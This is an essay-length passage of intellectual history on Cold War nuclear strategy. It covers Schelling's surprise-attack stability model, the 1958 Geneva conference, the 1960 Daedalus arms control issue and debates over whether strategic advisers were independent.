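The important quantity is how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that when side C's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, side R's chance rises by half a point. R then has a response slope of 0.5. If C's slope is also 0.5, a disturbance that adds one point to R's probability adds half a point to C's. That adds a quarter of a point to R's, which sets off a smaller round, and so on. The total increase for R is

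1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 points.

In general the disturbance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − product), called the multiplier, where the product is one side's slope times the other's. If the product is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the two sides settle at a somewhat higher level of danger. Schelling called such an equilibrium stable. If the product is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink and the danger keeps rising. The table shows the effect of a one-point disturbance to R's probability over three rounds.

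| Slope on each side | Product | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Final increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 2.47 | 3.00 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 3.67 | 5.45 | No limit |

The same disturbance ends up about four times as large when both slopes are 0.9 as when both are 0.5, even though the slopes are less than twice as high. Because the slopes multiply, a low slope on one side can stabilize both. If R reacts strongly, with a slope of 1.5, but C has a slope of only 0.4, the product is 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.5. If C does not react at all, R's alarm grows no further. A country can keep its slope low if its weapons can survive an attack.

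The formula applies to small disturbances, and a probability cannot rise above 1. Schelling also noted that a slope could be negative. When one side improves its warning, it becomes harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm, and the other side may decide to be more careful. Schelling did not estimate any slopes for the United States or the Soviet Union. Wilson solved the equations with simple invented functions and found one stable and one unstable equilibrium, but he pointed out that other numbers might leave no stable equilibrium within reach. The model therefore explains how a crisis could make itself worse, but it cannot be used to predict whether a real one would.

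Schelling then asked what the two sides could do about this. Even a stable equilibrium is wasteful, because each side protects itself against surprise in a way that makes a mistaken attack more likely. If the two countries are identical, both would prefer that neither had a warning system. One side's gain from surprise is the other's loss, so warning gives the pair no net benefit, while false alarms hurt both. This conclusion holds only if peace is still better than a successful surprise attack when neither side has warning.

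An agreement to be less jumpy would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can check a radar station but not how long a commander will wait for confirmation in a crisis. Schelling therefore suggested that the two sides work on things they could observe. Both could spend more on warning systems, and the richer country might pay to improve the poorer one's. Both could also build forces that were poorly suited to surprise attack. He warned that some technical improvements would backfire by encouraging each side to accept more false alarms.

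### Where stability came from

Most strategists came to equate stability with second-strike capability on both sides. Wilson argues that the two ideas began separately, and that Schelling brought the idea of stability from economics into nuclear strategy.

Schelling had trained in the 1940s as a follower of John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who explained slumps as a shortage of spending. Keynesians used a multiplier of the same form. If a government spends an extra dollar, someone receives it as income and spends part of it, which becomes someone else's income. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, national income eventually rises by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five dollars. Schelling studied such models in his dissertation and in every article he published in the 1940s.

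Wilson's evidence includes a graph of national income that Schelling published in 1947, in which two lines crossed. Schelling judged whether the equilibrium was stable by checking which line cut the other from below. In the 1958 paper he described the same test in words, without drawing the graph. In 1946 he had called an economic model without a finite multiplier "explosive", and he used the same word for the nuclear model. The economist Paul Samuelson had been impressed enough with one of Schelling's early graphs to name it the "Schelling diagram". By contrast, Schelling was a newcomer to game theory. By his own estimate he had spent perhaps a hundred hours on the standard textbook, and he dropped the game halfway through the paper. His assumption that each side treats the other's behaviour as fixed came from an older model of competition between two firms.

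The 1958 paper also contains little of what RAND already believed. Wilson found no sign that Schelling had read the 1956 base study or the Gaither report when he wrote the paper. Schelling did not distinguish first strikes from second strikes, and he suggested that both sides might do without warning systems, which was the opposite of RAND's advice.

Wilson then traces the language of stability through Wohlstetter's papers. In November 1957 Wohlstetter told military visitors that he rejected the common belief in a balance of terror, but he did not call the balance stable or unstable. Schelling's paper circulated at RAND in April 1958. In May Wohlstetter's lecture notes criticised optimism about "the stability of the balance of terror". In September, while drafting "The Delicate Balance of Terror", he wrote that the balance was "unstable", then crossed out the word and wrote instead that the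 balance was not automatic and that it took "great ingenuity and realism to devise a stable equilibrium". By the end of 1958 he had linked stability to the protective measures he had recommended for years.

Schelling moved toward Wohlstetter's view at the same time. He began a year at RAND in late summer 1958, and in December he finished "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", which became the next chapter of his book. In it he wrote that the balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back, a condition he could state without the slopes or the multiplier.

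Under the new definition, a limit that allowed both sides many missiles could be safer than one that allowed them few, because a country would have to cheat on a larger scale to leave the other unable to deter an attack. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling admitted that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

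Other strategists soon adopted the word. William Kaufmann had not used it in his 1954 essay on deterrence, but in the autumn of 1958 he argued for better-protected forces because deterrence had become "essentially unstable". Bernard Brodie quoted Schelling's definition in 1959. The Air Force's supporters could use the argument too. In December 1960 Air Force Magazine printed Schelling's essay on accidental war, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. The editors introduced it as a case for forces that could survive an attack and, if necessary, fight "all levels of hot war", although Schelling's model did not call for the ability to fight at all levels.

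The older view is that the idea grew out of the strategic problem. Wilson quotes Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote in *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966* (1991) that the stability doctrine developed "in a fairly natural way" from earlier work on vulnerability. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that Schelling had built on Wohlstetter's reasoning. Jervis argued that if both sides have vulnerable forces, the world is very dangerous even when nobody wants a war.

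Wilson's dates count against Jervis's version, since Schelling wrote his paper several months before Wohlstetter wrote "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Schelling's own recollection was closer to Jervis's. In a foreword published in 2013, he recalled the Gaither report and the Geneva conference on surprise attack, and said that Wohlstetter's essay had profoundly influenced him. He never accepted that his nuclear work had anything to do with his Keynesian training. Wilson, who interviewed him, attributes this to fallible memory, which is plausible after half a century.

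But the older view has better support than Wilson allows. RAND's 1956 base study linked stability to protected forces two years before Schelling's paper. The link between vulnerable forces and unwanted war also follows from Schelling's first model, which he abandoned, so it does not depend on Keynes. In that model, anything that makes a first strike less rewarding raises the threshold for attack.

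Wilson has shown where the second model came from, and that strategists used its vocabulary to defend basing policies they had already chosen. His suggestion that the later troubles of Keynesian economics should make people doubt nuclear stability is less convincing. Keynesian models failed in the 1970s because unemployment and inflation rose together, which has no bearing on how a Soviet general would react to an American alert. His more useful point is that "stability" had no fixed meaning. In 1956 another strategist, C. W. Sherwin, described a "truly stable state" as one in which his own country's cities and forces were safe and the enemy's were not, an arrangement that would be dangerous under Schelling's definition.

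### Did wars ever start this way?

Francis Gavin, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) that Schelling and his colleagues feared surprise attack and accidental war because they misunderstood how the two world wars had begun. He sees little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation have been the main causes of modern wars.

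Gavin argues that war with Japan was foreseeable, though many Americans remembered Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere. The Roosevelt administration had spent months demanding that Japan give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia and leave its alliance with Germany and Italy, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. The location surprised American officials, who had thought an attack on the Philippines much more probable.

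The strategists' other example was July 1914. In the version they knew, each European power had to mobilise quickly once its rivals did, and the timetables forced governments into a war that none of them wanted. Gavin says most historians now think political leaders made deliberate choices, knowing war might follow. He agrees with Trachtenberg that asking what diplomats should have done before and during the crisis is more useful than studying the military machinery.

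He finds the strategists' fears understandable, given that Pearl Harbor was less than twenty years past and satellites could not yet watch for an attack. In an interview, Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, he conceded "a hint of truth" in the view that war began by accident in 1914, since it grew in ways that those who started it had not hoped for. He also refers readers to a study by Andrew Szarejko that draws on American wars against Native Americans and takes a different view of accidental war.

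Gavin's history is persuasive, but it weakens the model less than he suggests. Schelling's examples in the 1958 paper were burglars and radar, not the events of 1914. He also did not assume that war starts without a prior confrontation, since the burglar is already in the house when the trouble starts. In the second model, a political quarrel can supply the first disturbance, and the slopes determine how much worse it becomes. The same quarrel raises the danger by a third if both slopes are 0.5, and more than fivefold if they are 0.9. Good diplomacy can prevent the quarrel, and well-protected forces can keep the slopes low, so a government has reason to want both.

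Pearl Harbor fits only part of Schelling's model. Japan's leaders expected war and struck first to destroy the American fleet while it was exposed, but they were also pursuing an empire, so this was hardly a war that neither side wanted.

The record of wars before 1945 is also a poor guide to a war fought with missiles that arrive in half an hour. Schelling thought leaders were unlikely to choose a nuclear war deliberately, because they would lose far more than they could gain. If he was right, accidents and misjudgements, even if rare, would make up a larger share of the risk of war than they had in the past.

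People in government had practical reasons to worry. By October 1957 SAC had up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. When its commander, General Thomas Power, explained the fail-safe procedure to the National Security Council in April 1958, Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for a real attack and launch their own weapons. That same month Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described American and Soviet bombers meeting over the Arctic, with each side concluding that the other had started a war. Gromyko was making propaganda, but Dulles had no such motive in a secret meeting.

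The fear of accidental war may itself make leaders more careful. Avey (2023) reviewed books by scholars sceptical that nuclear weapons had transformed world politics, and found that even their arguments supported the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation restrains states from going to war. This supports Schelling against Gavin, because the danger can shape policy without ever having caused a war. But it fits poorly with Schelling's second model, in which a frightened government normally becomes quicker to shoot. If a president responds to an alarming report by demanding more evidence, his response has a negative slope in that model, and if the other side still reacts in the usual way, his caution reduces the original disturbance.

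## The seminars, the Daedalus issue and who paid for them

### The Geneva conference on surprise attack

In November 1958, some months after Schelling wrote his first paper on surprise attack, American and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent one, but they agreed on nothing. Scientists, officers and strategists had all worked on the problem to prepare for the conference, and some of them continued at Harvard and MIT after it ended.

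The American government wanted the talks to stay technical, but James Killian of MIT, Eisenhower's science adviser, doubted that they could. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, he warned that technical questions were bound up with political and military ones, and that any discussion with the Soviets would soon turn to limits on weapons.

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, led the small group that studied the problem for the government that summer. Its members included General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded SAC until 1957, Richard Bissell of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the MIT physicist Jerrold Zacharias. In its secret report of 15 August, the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded that inspection alone could do little to prevent a massive attack. Missiles were shortening warning time, and signs of the enemy's intentions would become more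 ambiguous. Inspectors could still help to prevent an accidental war, because a government that knew more about the other side's forces would be less likely to answer one stray explosion with a full attack.

The group thought the two countries would probably have to limit the size or readiness of their forces to reduce the danger of a deliberate attack, so that an attacker would gain less. It also thought stability would depend heavily on how well each country protected its own retaliatory forces. LeMay signed the report with the others, even though the scientists advising the group expected limits on bombers alone to hurt the American air force more than the Soviet one.

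Three analysts then tried to find a way to calculate stability. In *Stability*, a top secret paper that circulated in 40 copies, McRae, Lowry and Harrison (1958) assumed that a rational attacker has two thresholds: the most damage it will accept to its own cities, and the damage it must do to the enemy's cities for the attack to succeed. They called damage above either threshold critical, which gave four possible outcomes.

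| Damage to the attacker | Damage to the country attacked | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | Critical | Has a motive to attack |
| Tolerable | Tolerable | Undecided |
| Critical | Critical | Deterred |
| Critical | Tolerable | Most strongly deterred |

The analysts applied the table twice, once to a Soviet first strike and once to an American one. Suppose a Soviet attack would end in critical damage to both countries, but an American attack would destroy the Soviet Union with only tolerable damage to the United States. McRae and his co-authors classed this situation as unstable, even though the Soviet Union would have no motive to attack, because Soviet leaders would fear an American strike and have good reason to break any agreement and build up their forces in secret.

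They estimated that fewer than 100 second-generation Soviet missiles, if they reached their targets, could destroy the United States beyond recovery. They concluded that without almost perfect controls or an effective missile defence, the best available stability would rest on fear of mutual annihilation.

Before the conference, delegates from five Western countries met in Washington, where Wohlstetter's unpublished draft of "The Delicate Balance of Terror" circulated. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Schelling recalled that the draft had an immediate impact. Wohlstetter also advised the American delegation.

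The conference lasted from 10 November to 18 December. William Foster, who had helped direct the Gaither panel, led the Americans under instructions to discuss only technical and military questions. The Soviet delegates wanted to link any measures to disarmament. They proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany, and argued that inspection could at best give warning of an attack. Michael Gerson, in his chapter of the same volume, blames the conference's failure on these incompatible aims.

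The Soviet argument was close to what Kistiakowsky's group had told Washington in August, so the Americans were defending a position that their own experts thought inadequate. But the Soviet remedies would have weakened the Western alliance in Germany, and the Soviet delegates refused to discuss long-range missiles.

The CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959) preserves a memorandum in which the American missile specialists described their difficulties to Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer on the delegation. They did not know whether Soviet missiles would be mobile or fixed, so they struggled to design an inspection system that would cover both. They could not be candid with their French and Italian colleagues about either side's missiles, so they took technical details from *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine. Their instructions had ruled out any discussion of arms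 limits, and they recommended studying the subject before another meeting.

Kistiakowsky came home more worried about inspection than when he left. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he said inspectors would learn where American forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal. He now thought inspection made sense only together with limits on weapons, because inspectors would then have ample time to check numbers and would not have to detect an attack at the last moment.

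Foster reached a similar view and told Dulles that it would be useless to resume the talks on the same narrow basis. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, Foster also explained that Soviet officials valued secrecy so highly because hiding their missile bases protected them about as well as hardening them would have. Inspection could therefore have made a first strike easier by showing the attacker where to aim, the opposite of what Eisenhower had intended with Open Skies.

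The Soviets had also come better prepared than the Americans. Kistiakowsky told the president that the Soviet Union had kept a strong group working on disarmament since the Second World War, and that its delegates instantly saw the weak points in American proposals. Killian asked for a sustained study within the government, and Eisenhower agreed.

### The discussion groups around Boston

Much of the thinking of the next two years happened in and around Harvard and MIT. Wiesner wrote in the autumn of 1960 that discussion groups and seminars on arms limitation had been meeting in the Boston area for two years and had suffered badly from a lack of published material.

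Some members came to the subject from the study of deterrence and others from the campaign for disarmament. In his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders*, Wilson (2014) argues that arms control grew out of the mixing of the two groups, and that its early members did not share a single doctrine. They disagreed even about stability. *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability* (2014), CISAC's summary of a talk Wilson gave at Stanford, contrasts the strategists' idea of stability with Wiesner's.

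The strategists judged the forces at a given moment by whether either side could disarm the other by striking first, so they could be satisfied with two large, well-protected arsenals. Wiesner was a control engineer, used to systems that measure and correct their own errors, as a thermostat does. He wanted comprehensive agreements that would go on correcting the arms race over many years, which gave governments a reason to keep negotiating after they had protected their forces.

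Two institutions gave these people somewhere to meet. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society based near Boston, had a committee on the technical problems of arms limitation. John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, chaired it, and the MIT physicist Bernard Feld ran its operating committee. The other institution was Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where Robert Bowie was director, Henry Kissinger was associate director, and Schelling also worked. Bowie, Kissinger, Edsall and Feld all served on the board that planned the Academy's special issue on arms control.

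### How the Daedalus issue came about

The issue began with an essay on arms control by Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and who was outside the circle of strategists. He wrote it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published it in February 1960. The physicist Victor Weisskopf showed a draft to Gerald Holton, the editor of the Academy's quarterly, *Daedalus*. In a letter to Szilard on 25 May, Holton (1960) wrote that the essay had "triggered the chain of events" that produced the issue.

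This might have been kindness to a sick man, but Holton repeated it in September, adding that he had scheduled the issue at very short notice. Holton titled the issue *Arms Control*, and his preface did not mention Szilard. He wrote that professional discussion of the subject had improved so much by late 1959 that he could assemble a collection that would have been impossible a year earlier. The two explanations are compatible, since Szilard's essay persuaded Holton to act and the seminars had already produced people who could write the articles.

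Szilard has no article in the *Daedalus* issue. He offered Holton an article he had written for *Look* magazine, and in September sent a longer manuscript. Holton declined the manuscript because the journal gave each issue to a single topic and planned about a year ahead.

Wiesner chaired the guest board. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, an air defence research centre, served as guest editor and drew up the table of contents. The letters commissioning the essays gave the authors three aims: to present possible routes to arms control and the obstacles, to explore how large and complicated the task was, and to illustrate the main considerations for national policy. Holton chose authors who could represent American points of view, because any treaty would have to satisfy the government's advisers and the Senate. A confidential outline also listed foreigners who might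 comment, including Bertrand Russell and the Soviet scientist E. K. Fedorov, but Holton held the foreign comments over to the next issue.

The authors sent in drafts during the spring, and the organisers circulated them before a closed conference at the Academy on 20 and 21 May 1960. Most of the authors came, along with about forty others. Those present included Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, his collaborator on the base study; Paul Nitze, who had drafted a founding document of American Cold War policy in 1950; the sociologist David Riesman; and Howard Raiffa and Duncan Luce, who had written a leading textbook on game theory. The argument continued by post afterwards, and several authors substantially rewrote their essays.

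The Johnson Foundation, a private charity in Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the project. Holton thanked its president, Leslie Paffrath, for deciding quickly, and wrote that the Academy might otherwise have missed the chance to hold a conference and publish an issue on this scale.

*Arms Control* appeared in September, about four months after the conference, with twenty essays and a critical bibliography. Contributors ranged from Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, and Senator Hubert Humphrey wrote about how the government should organise its arms control work. A commercial publisher brought out a book version in 1961. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on arms control. The Academy has an obvious interest in that story, but the issue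 certainly gave newcomers a source book. In May, Szilard had complained on television that the subject had none.

### The Summer Study and the faculty seminar

A few weeks after the conference, many of the same people began a longer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling remembered about twenty regular members and a dozen visitors. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012), by Michael Krepon, names Brennan, Schelling, Halperin, Wiesner, Feld, Rowen and Weisskopf among them, along with the physicist Hans Bethe and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn. Schelling wrote that MIT organised the study, but one of the resulting volumes credits the American Academy, which also published the participants' collected papers. The distinction may not have mattered much at the time, because so many people belonged to both institutions.

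Those papers were a cheaply produced volume of seminar notes, rough calculations and short essays in which the members tried out arguments. John Phelps rejected complete disarmament because it might leave the United States with little control over what followed. He also doubted that an unregulated arms race would become stable by itself. He preferred an agreement under which each side kept forces that could retaliate but not disarm the other.

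Schelling suggested that the kind of weapons mattered more than the number. If each country builds forces to strike first, it must respond whenever the other adds weapons, and the race may have no limit. If each builds forces to retaliate, it can stop once enough of its weapons would survive an attack. He therefore proposed that the two governments see whether they could agree on slowing the race and on understanding each other's programmes before looking for an ideal number of weapons.

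Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, thought that restraint could work without precise rules. In his view, a law against disorderly conduct is more effective because it is vague. Similarly, a military restraint that most countries observed for long enough could become a custom that governments would hesitate to break. Fisher's argument gave tacit cooperation a legal basis, whereas Schelling had approached it through bargaining.

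Krepon traces both the book version of the *Daedalus* issue and Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* to the summer of 1960. This is only partly right for the *Daedalus* book, because Holton had most of the essays by 25 May and the summer's discussions could have affected those essays only in revision.

Schelling and Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*, but the book also reported the views of a few dozen colleagues. Schelling wrote in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that the book reflected most of the study group's conclusions. A joint Harvard-MIT faculty seminar, some of whose members later joined the government, then criticised the book's hypotheses through the autumn.

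### Writing in the open about secret weapons

Many of these people held security clearances, and some of their best work was secret. Wiesner denied that secrecy had held back public discussion. In his foreword to *Arms Control*, he observed that technical journals, newspaper columns and even the *Congressional Record* already carried much that officials regarded as secret. He argued that there was little public writing on arms control because hardly anyone had done the work. Even the classified literature contained little on the subject.

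The use of *Aviation Week* at Geneva supports his claim, at least on missiles. It also helped that the central ideas did not depend on secret facts. McRae and his co-authors needed estimates of Soviet forces and American vulnerability to calculate how stable a particular balance was, but anyone could have followed their four outcomes without those estimates. Schelling's models contained no real data. An author could therefore publish the reasoning and leave out the secret numbers.

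Publication still depended partly on editors. *Foreign Affairs* was going to print Schelling's "Surprise Attack and Disarmament" around the same time as Wohlstetter's article, but according to Gerson a senior editor decided against it, for reasons that remain unclear. The paper still reached readers through RAND and then in Schelling's book.

Readers of *Daedalus* could not check how far the authors' secret knowledge supported their conclusions. Nearly all the authors had worked closely with the government on military or political questions during the previous decade. Wiesner offered this experience as a reason for confidence, but it also gave readers reason to ask whom the authors were working for.

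### Wilson's case against the advisers

Wilson made that question the subject of *Strange Stability* (2025). In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he described the usual story as one in which independent scientists restrained the arms race from inside the government. He thinks they were not independent but represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, and that those institutions' interests shaped what they said about stability. He calls them "R&D elites" and says that, whatever else they disagreed about, they always wanted more research to make better weapons.

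In Wilson's account, they also spent enormous effort arguing against disarmament. They said nobody could verify it and it would be unstable, because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson points out that this argument was very convenient for organisations that depended on developing weapons.

One of his cases concerns missile defence. Wilson described in his dissertation how, in the 1960s, leading scientists working as contract consultants to the government secretly studied whether lasers could destroy ballistic missiles. Their calculations and experiments helped to found a new branch of physics, nonlinear optics. Later in the decade, arms control experts campaigned against missile defences. They joined residents who did not want the installations near their homes and criticised defence policy before Congress, while continuing to use their connections in the White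 House.

In *Strange Stability*, an assessment of the book, Matias (2026) highlights Wilson's phrase for the doctrine behind such work, "development without deployment". An adviser who followed it could oppose building a missile defence and still support paying scientists to study one. This position could be honest, since a country may reasonably want to understand a weapon its enemy might build. But it meant the adviser's opposition never threatened the research budget.

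The arms control thinkers of 1960 had similar ties. The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work, and Wohlstetter, Rowen and Herman Kahn, who wrote for *Daedalus*, all worked there. Brennan edited the issue while working at a military research laboratory. Colonel Richard Leghorn, who attended the May conference, ran Itek, a company that made cameras for the Corona spy satellites. Wiesner advised the president on science and directed an electronics laboratory at MIT, and he wrote openly that he had worked for fifteen years to give the country a strong defence.

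Reviewers outside the field of nuclear strategy have welcomed the book. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025) called it eye-opening and stressed that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. The podcast Skipped History's *Preparing for Peace by Preparing for Nuclear War* likewise says they often profited from a race they claimed to oppose. Wilson's own claim in the interview is subtler. He says that some of these scientists served the weapons establishment without realising it. This is a claim about influence, and it could be true even if none of them took a position for money.

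That version is more believable but harder to prove. To show that an institution shaped a scientist's opinion, a historian needs some sign that the scientist would otherwise have thought differently. Contracts alone don't show this, because governments tend to hire people who already share their assumptions.

The record of 1958 to 1960 supports Wilson on some points. Kistiakowsky's group, the Geneva delegation and the Summer Study all gave serious attention to limits on weapons, but Phelps dismissed complete disarmament in a few words. Wiesner's foreword ended with a call for large-scale research and development, although he meant research on arms control. The *Daedalus* board moved Fromm's essay on unilateral disarmament from "major issues" in the confidential outline to "related techniques and issues" in the printed volume. This last change is weak evidence, because the essays on public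 opinion and diplomacy ended up in that section too.

The group did not shut disarmament out completely, though. The editors published Fromm, and Wiesner contributed an essay on comprehensive arms limitation. A private foundation, not a weapons maker, paid for the issue. Wiesner also wrote that both countries already had enough explosives to kill each other several times over, a point that someone promoting weapons would be unlikely to emphasise.

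The idea of stability was also useful to more than one military service. Gerson describes how Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, argued that a small number of missiles on submarines would deter an attack better than a large force on land. This helped the Navy compete with the Air Force for money, which fits Wilson's argument, but it also supported having a smaller arsenal. The Air Force could use the same idea to justify spending money to protect a large one, so an adviser's belief in stability did not by itself determine which weapons he supported.

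### Was access worth the price?

The defence of these ties is that nobody could have done useful work without them. During the preparations in Washington, a lack of clearances hampered discussion of some key points, and at Geneva the Americans faced Soviet experts who had studied disarmament for years. Holton's remark about the Senate suggests a second reason. A proposal that the government's advisers found unacceptable would never become a treaty, so it made sense to write with and for those advisers.

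Wiesner's account of secrecy weakens the first part of this defence. If trade magazines and the *Congressional Record* carried most of what an author needed, someone with no clearance or contract could have written about arms control almost as well. Szilard, for example, worked outside both RAND and the government, and his essay still led to the most important publication in the field.

Secret information did not always improve an adviser's judgement. After Geneva, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower he believed the Soviet Union already had an operational force of long-range missiles, a more alarming view than American intelligence held. Eisenhower accepted that this was possible but questioned the missiles' number and accuracy. He thought Soviet leaders would need at least a few years to build enough of them to stop fearing retaliation. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that he had been right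 to doubt the numbers.

The case for access to officials is stronger than the case for access to secrets. Szilard's essay influenced an editor, but Kistiakowsky and Killian could tell the president in person that inspection without arms limits was a mistake, and he listened. To keep that access, such advisers had to remain acceptable to the government. Fromm had no such position to protect and could argue for unilateral disarmament in the same journal in which Wiesner, a presidential adviser, doubted that either side could safely attempt it.

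## What the new arms control theory said

Schelling set out the new theory in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, his essay for the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, and in *Strategy and Arms Control*, his book with Halperin. The other contributors to the issue accepted only parts of the theory, and several still hoped to abolish nuclear weapons.

### Three aims

Schelling and Halperin began by observing that even enemies share some interests, since a nuclear war could ruin both. In passages that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk, they gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of a war if one breaks out. They thought the aims of military strategy should be "substantially the same". On this view, an officer who orders shelters for bombers and a diplomat who negotiates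 about surprise attack are working on the same problem.

Supporters of disarmament usually judged a proposal by whether it reduced the number of weapons. Schelling wanted governments to judge it by whether it made war less likely, which he thought might require more weapons, fewer weapons, different ones, or the same ones under new rules. Officials liked to defend measures against surprise attack as steps toward total disarmament. Schelling found this confused, because these measures were meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate.

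The aims can conflict. Shelters and submarines may make war less likely, but they are expensive, and Schelling pointed out that arms control of this kind might not save any money. He wrote that the budgetary side of the arms race did not much impress him.

His theory did not require the two governments to trust each other. He suspected that pretending to trust would hinder them, because each side had to see clearly why the other would cooperate. Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass and even swapped spies to give each other reliable information.

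### Weapons that can only retaliate

Schelling came to the unsettling conclusion that weapons able to kill civilians but unable to destroy the enemy's weapons could be the safer kind. Suppose two countries have missiles that can hit a city but are not accurate enough to destroy a missile in an underground silo. If one country strikes first, it kills millions of people, but the other's missiles survive and destroy its cities in return. Neither side gains by going first, so both can wait in a crisis. If both countries' missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos, striking first could save many of the attacker's own people, which would put both countries back in the position of the householder and the burglar.

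Schelling compared the first situation to an exchange of hostages. By the same reasoning, he doubted that the two sides should necessarily want to ban "dirty" bombs, which spread a lot of radioactive fallout. Fallout acts too slowly to help an attacker prevent retaliation, but it makes retaliation deadlier.

Real weapons are harder to classify. A missile submarine is hard to find, and its small, fairly inaccurate missiles threaten cities more than silos. But it can also approach an enemy coast and fire at bomber bases with almost no warning. A reconnaissance satellite can warn of an attack or find targets for one. Schelling expected experts to disagree about such cases and new technology to overturn their conclusions. For example, the two sides might ban very accurate guidance and then learn that mobile missiles, which are hard to hit, could not work without it.

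In *Arms Control*, the *Daedalus* issue, Herman Kahn objected to judging weapons only by how well they deter. He imagined a "Doomsday Machine", costing perhaps $10 billion, that would automatically destroy the earth if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine would probably beat every real weapon on all of these except controllability. But almost everyone he described it to rejected it, because if deterrence failed it would kill everybody and no one could intervene. Kahn saw many of the same faults, in a milder form, in what he called a "Suicide Pact Machine", an arrangement in which two countries threaten each other's people and neither builds effective defences.

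His objection shows that preventing a war can conflict with limiting its damage. A country can save lives by building fallout shelters or by destroying enemy missiles before they are launched, but preparing to do either may make the enemy fear a first strike. Schelling suspected that the American government neglected civil defence partly because it did not want to open a new branch of the arms race. He had a stronger case than Kahn on how to prevent a war, but he asked people to accept that they would be almost defenceless if prevention failed.

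### Restraint without treaties

Schelling thought diplomats paid too much attention to treaties. When he wrote, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had gone nearly two years without a known nuclear test, although they had signed no agreement and had no right to inspect one another. Each expected the others to resume testing if it did. A treaty would depend mainly on the same expectation, so Schelling counted the moratorium as arms control.

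Schelling found other examples. American bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines, and the Soviets could presumably see on radar that they did. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or assassinated its leaders. Both avoided sending their own troops to fight each other in limited wars, and in Korea both had respected rather artificial distinctions, such as the one between Chinese "volunteers" and regular soldiers. Schelling thought the two sides would probably also avoid nuclear weapons in some future limited war, even though both often officially denied that a serious war could be fought without them.

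Such rules have to be simple because nobody writes them down. Two governments can recognise a rule against any use of nuclear weapons, or one based on a border or a coastline. They are unlikely to arrive separately at a rule that permits small nuclear weapons against certain targets. Schelling therefore expected a halt to all tests to last longer than one with exceptions. A complete halt might favour one side, but neither side would have dictated its terms to the other.

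Each government also had to make its intentions clear. If the United States spent more on submarines and well-protected missiles to reduce the pressure to strike quickly, Soviet generals might notice only the larger American defence budget. Schelling suggested showing the purpose in the details. For instance, bombers on airborne alert could fly routes that kept them safe without bringing them closer to their targets. He also wanted American officials to explain the policy consistently at home, where Soviet observers would be listening, but he doubted that the Pentagon, the diplomats and Congress could keep to one message. If the government's public disarmament proposals contradicted its real policy, he thought they should at least be obviously insincere, so that Moscow would know to look elsewhere for the real policy.

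The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming tests in September 1961, but the restraint on using nuclear weapons in limited wars has lasted. One likely reason is that both sides wanted more tests for military purposes, whereas using a nuclear weapon in a small war risked starting a much larger one.

### Accidents, crises and surrender

Kahn described how an accident might lead to war even if both governments behaved sensibly. In his example, an American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States, and its commander reports the mistake before they land. The Soviets see the explosions, fear that Washington will blame them, and consider attacking first. The Americans know the Soviets are innocent, but they cannot be sure the Soviets realize the Americans know, so they too consider attacking.

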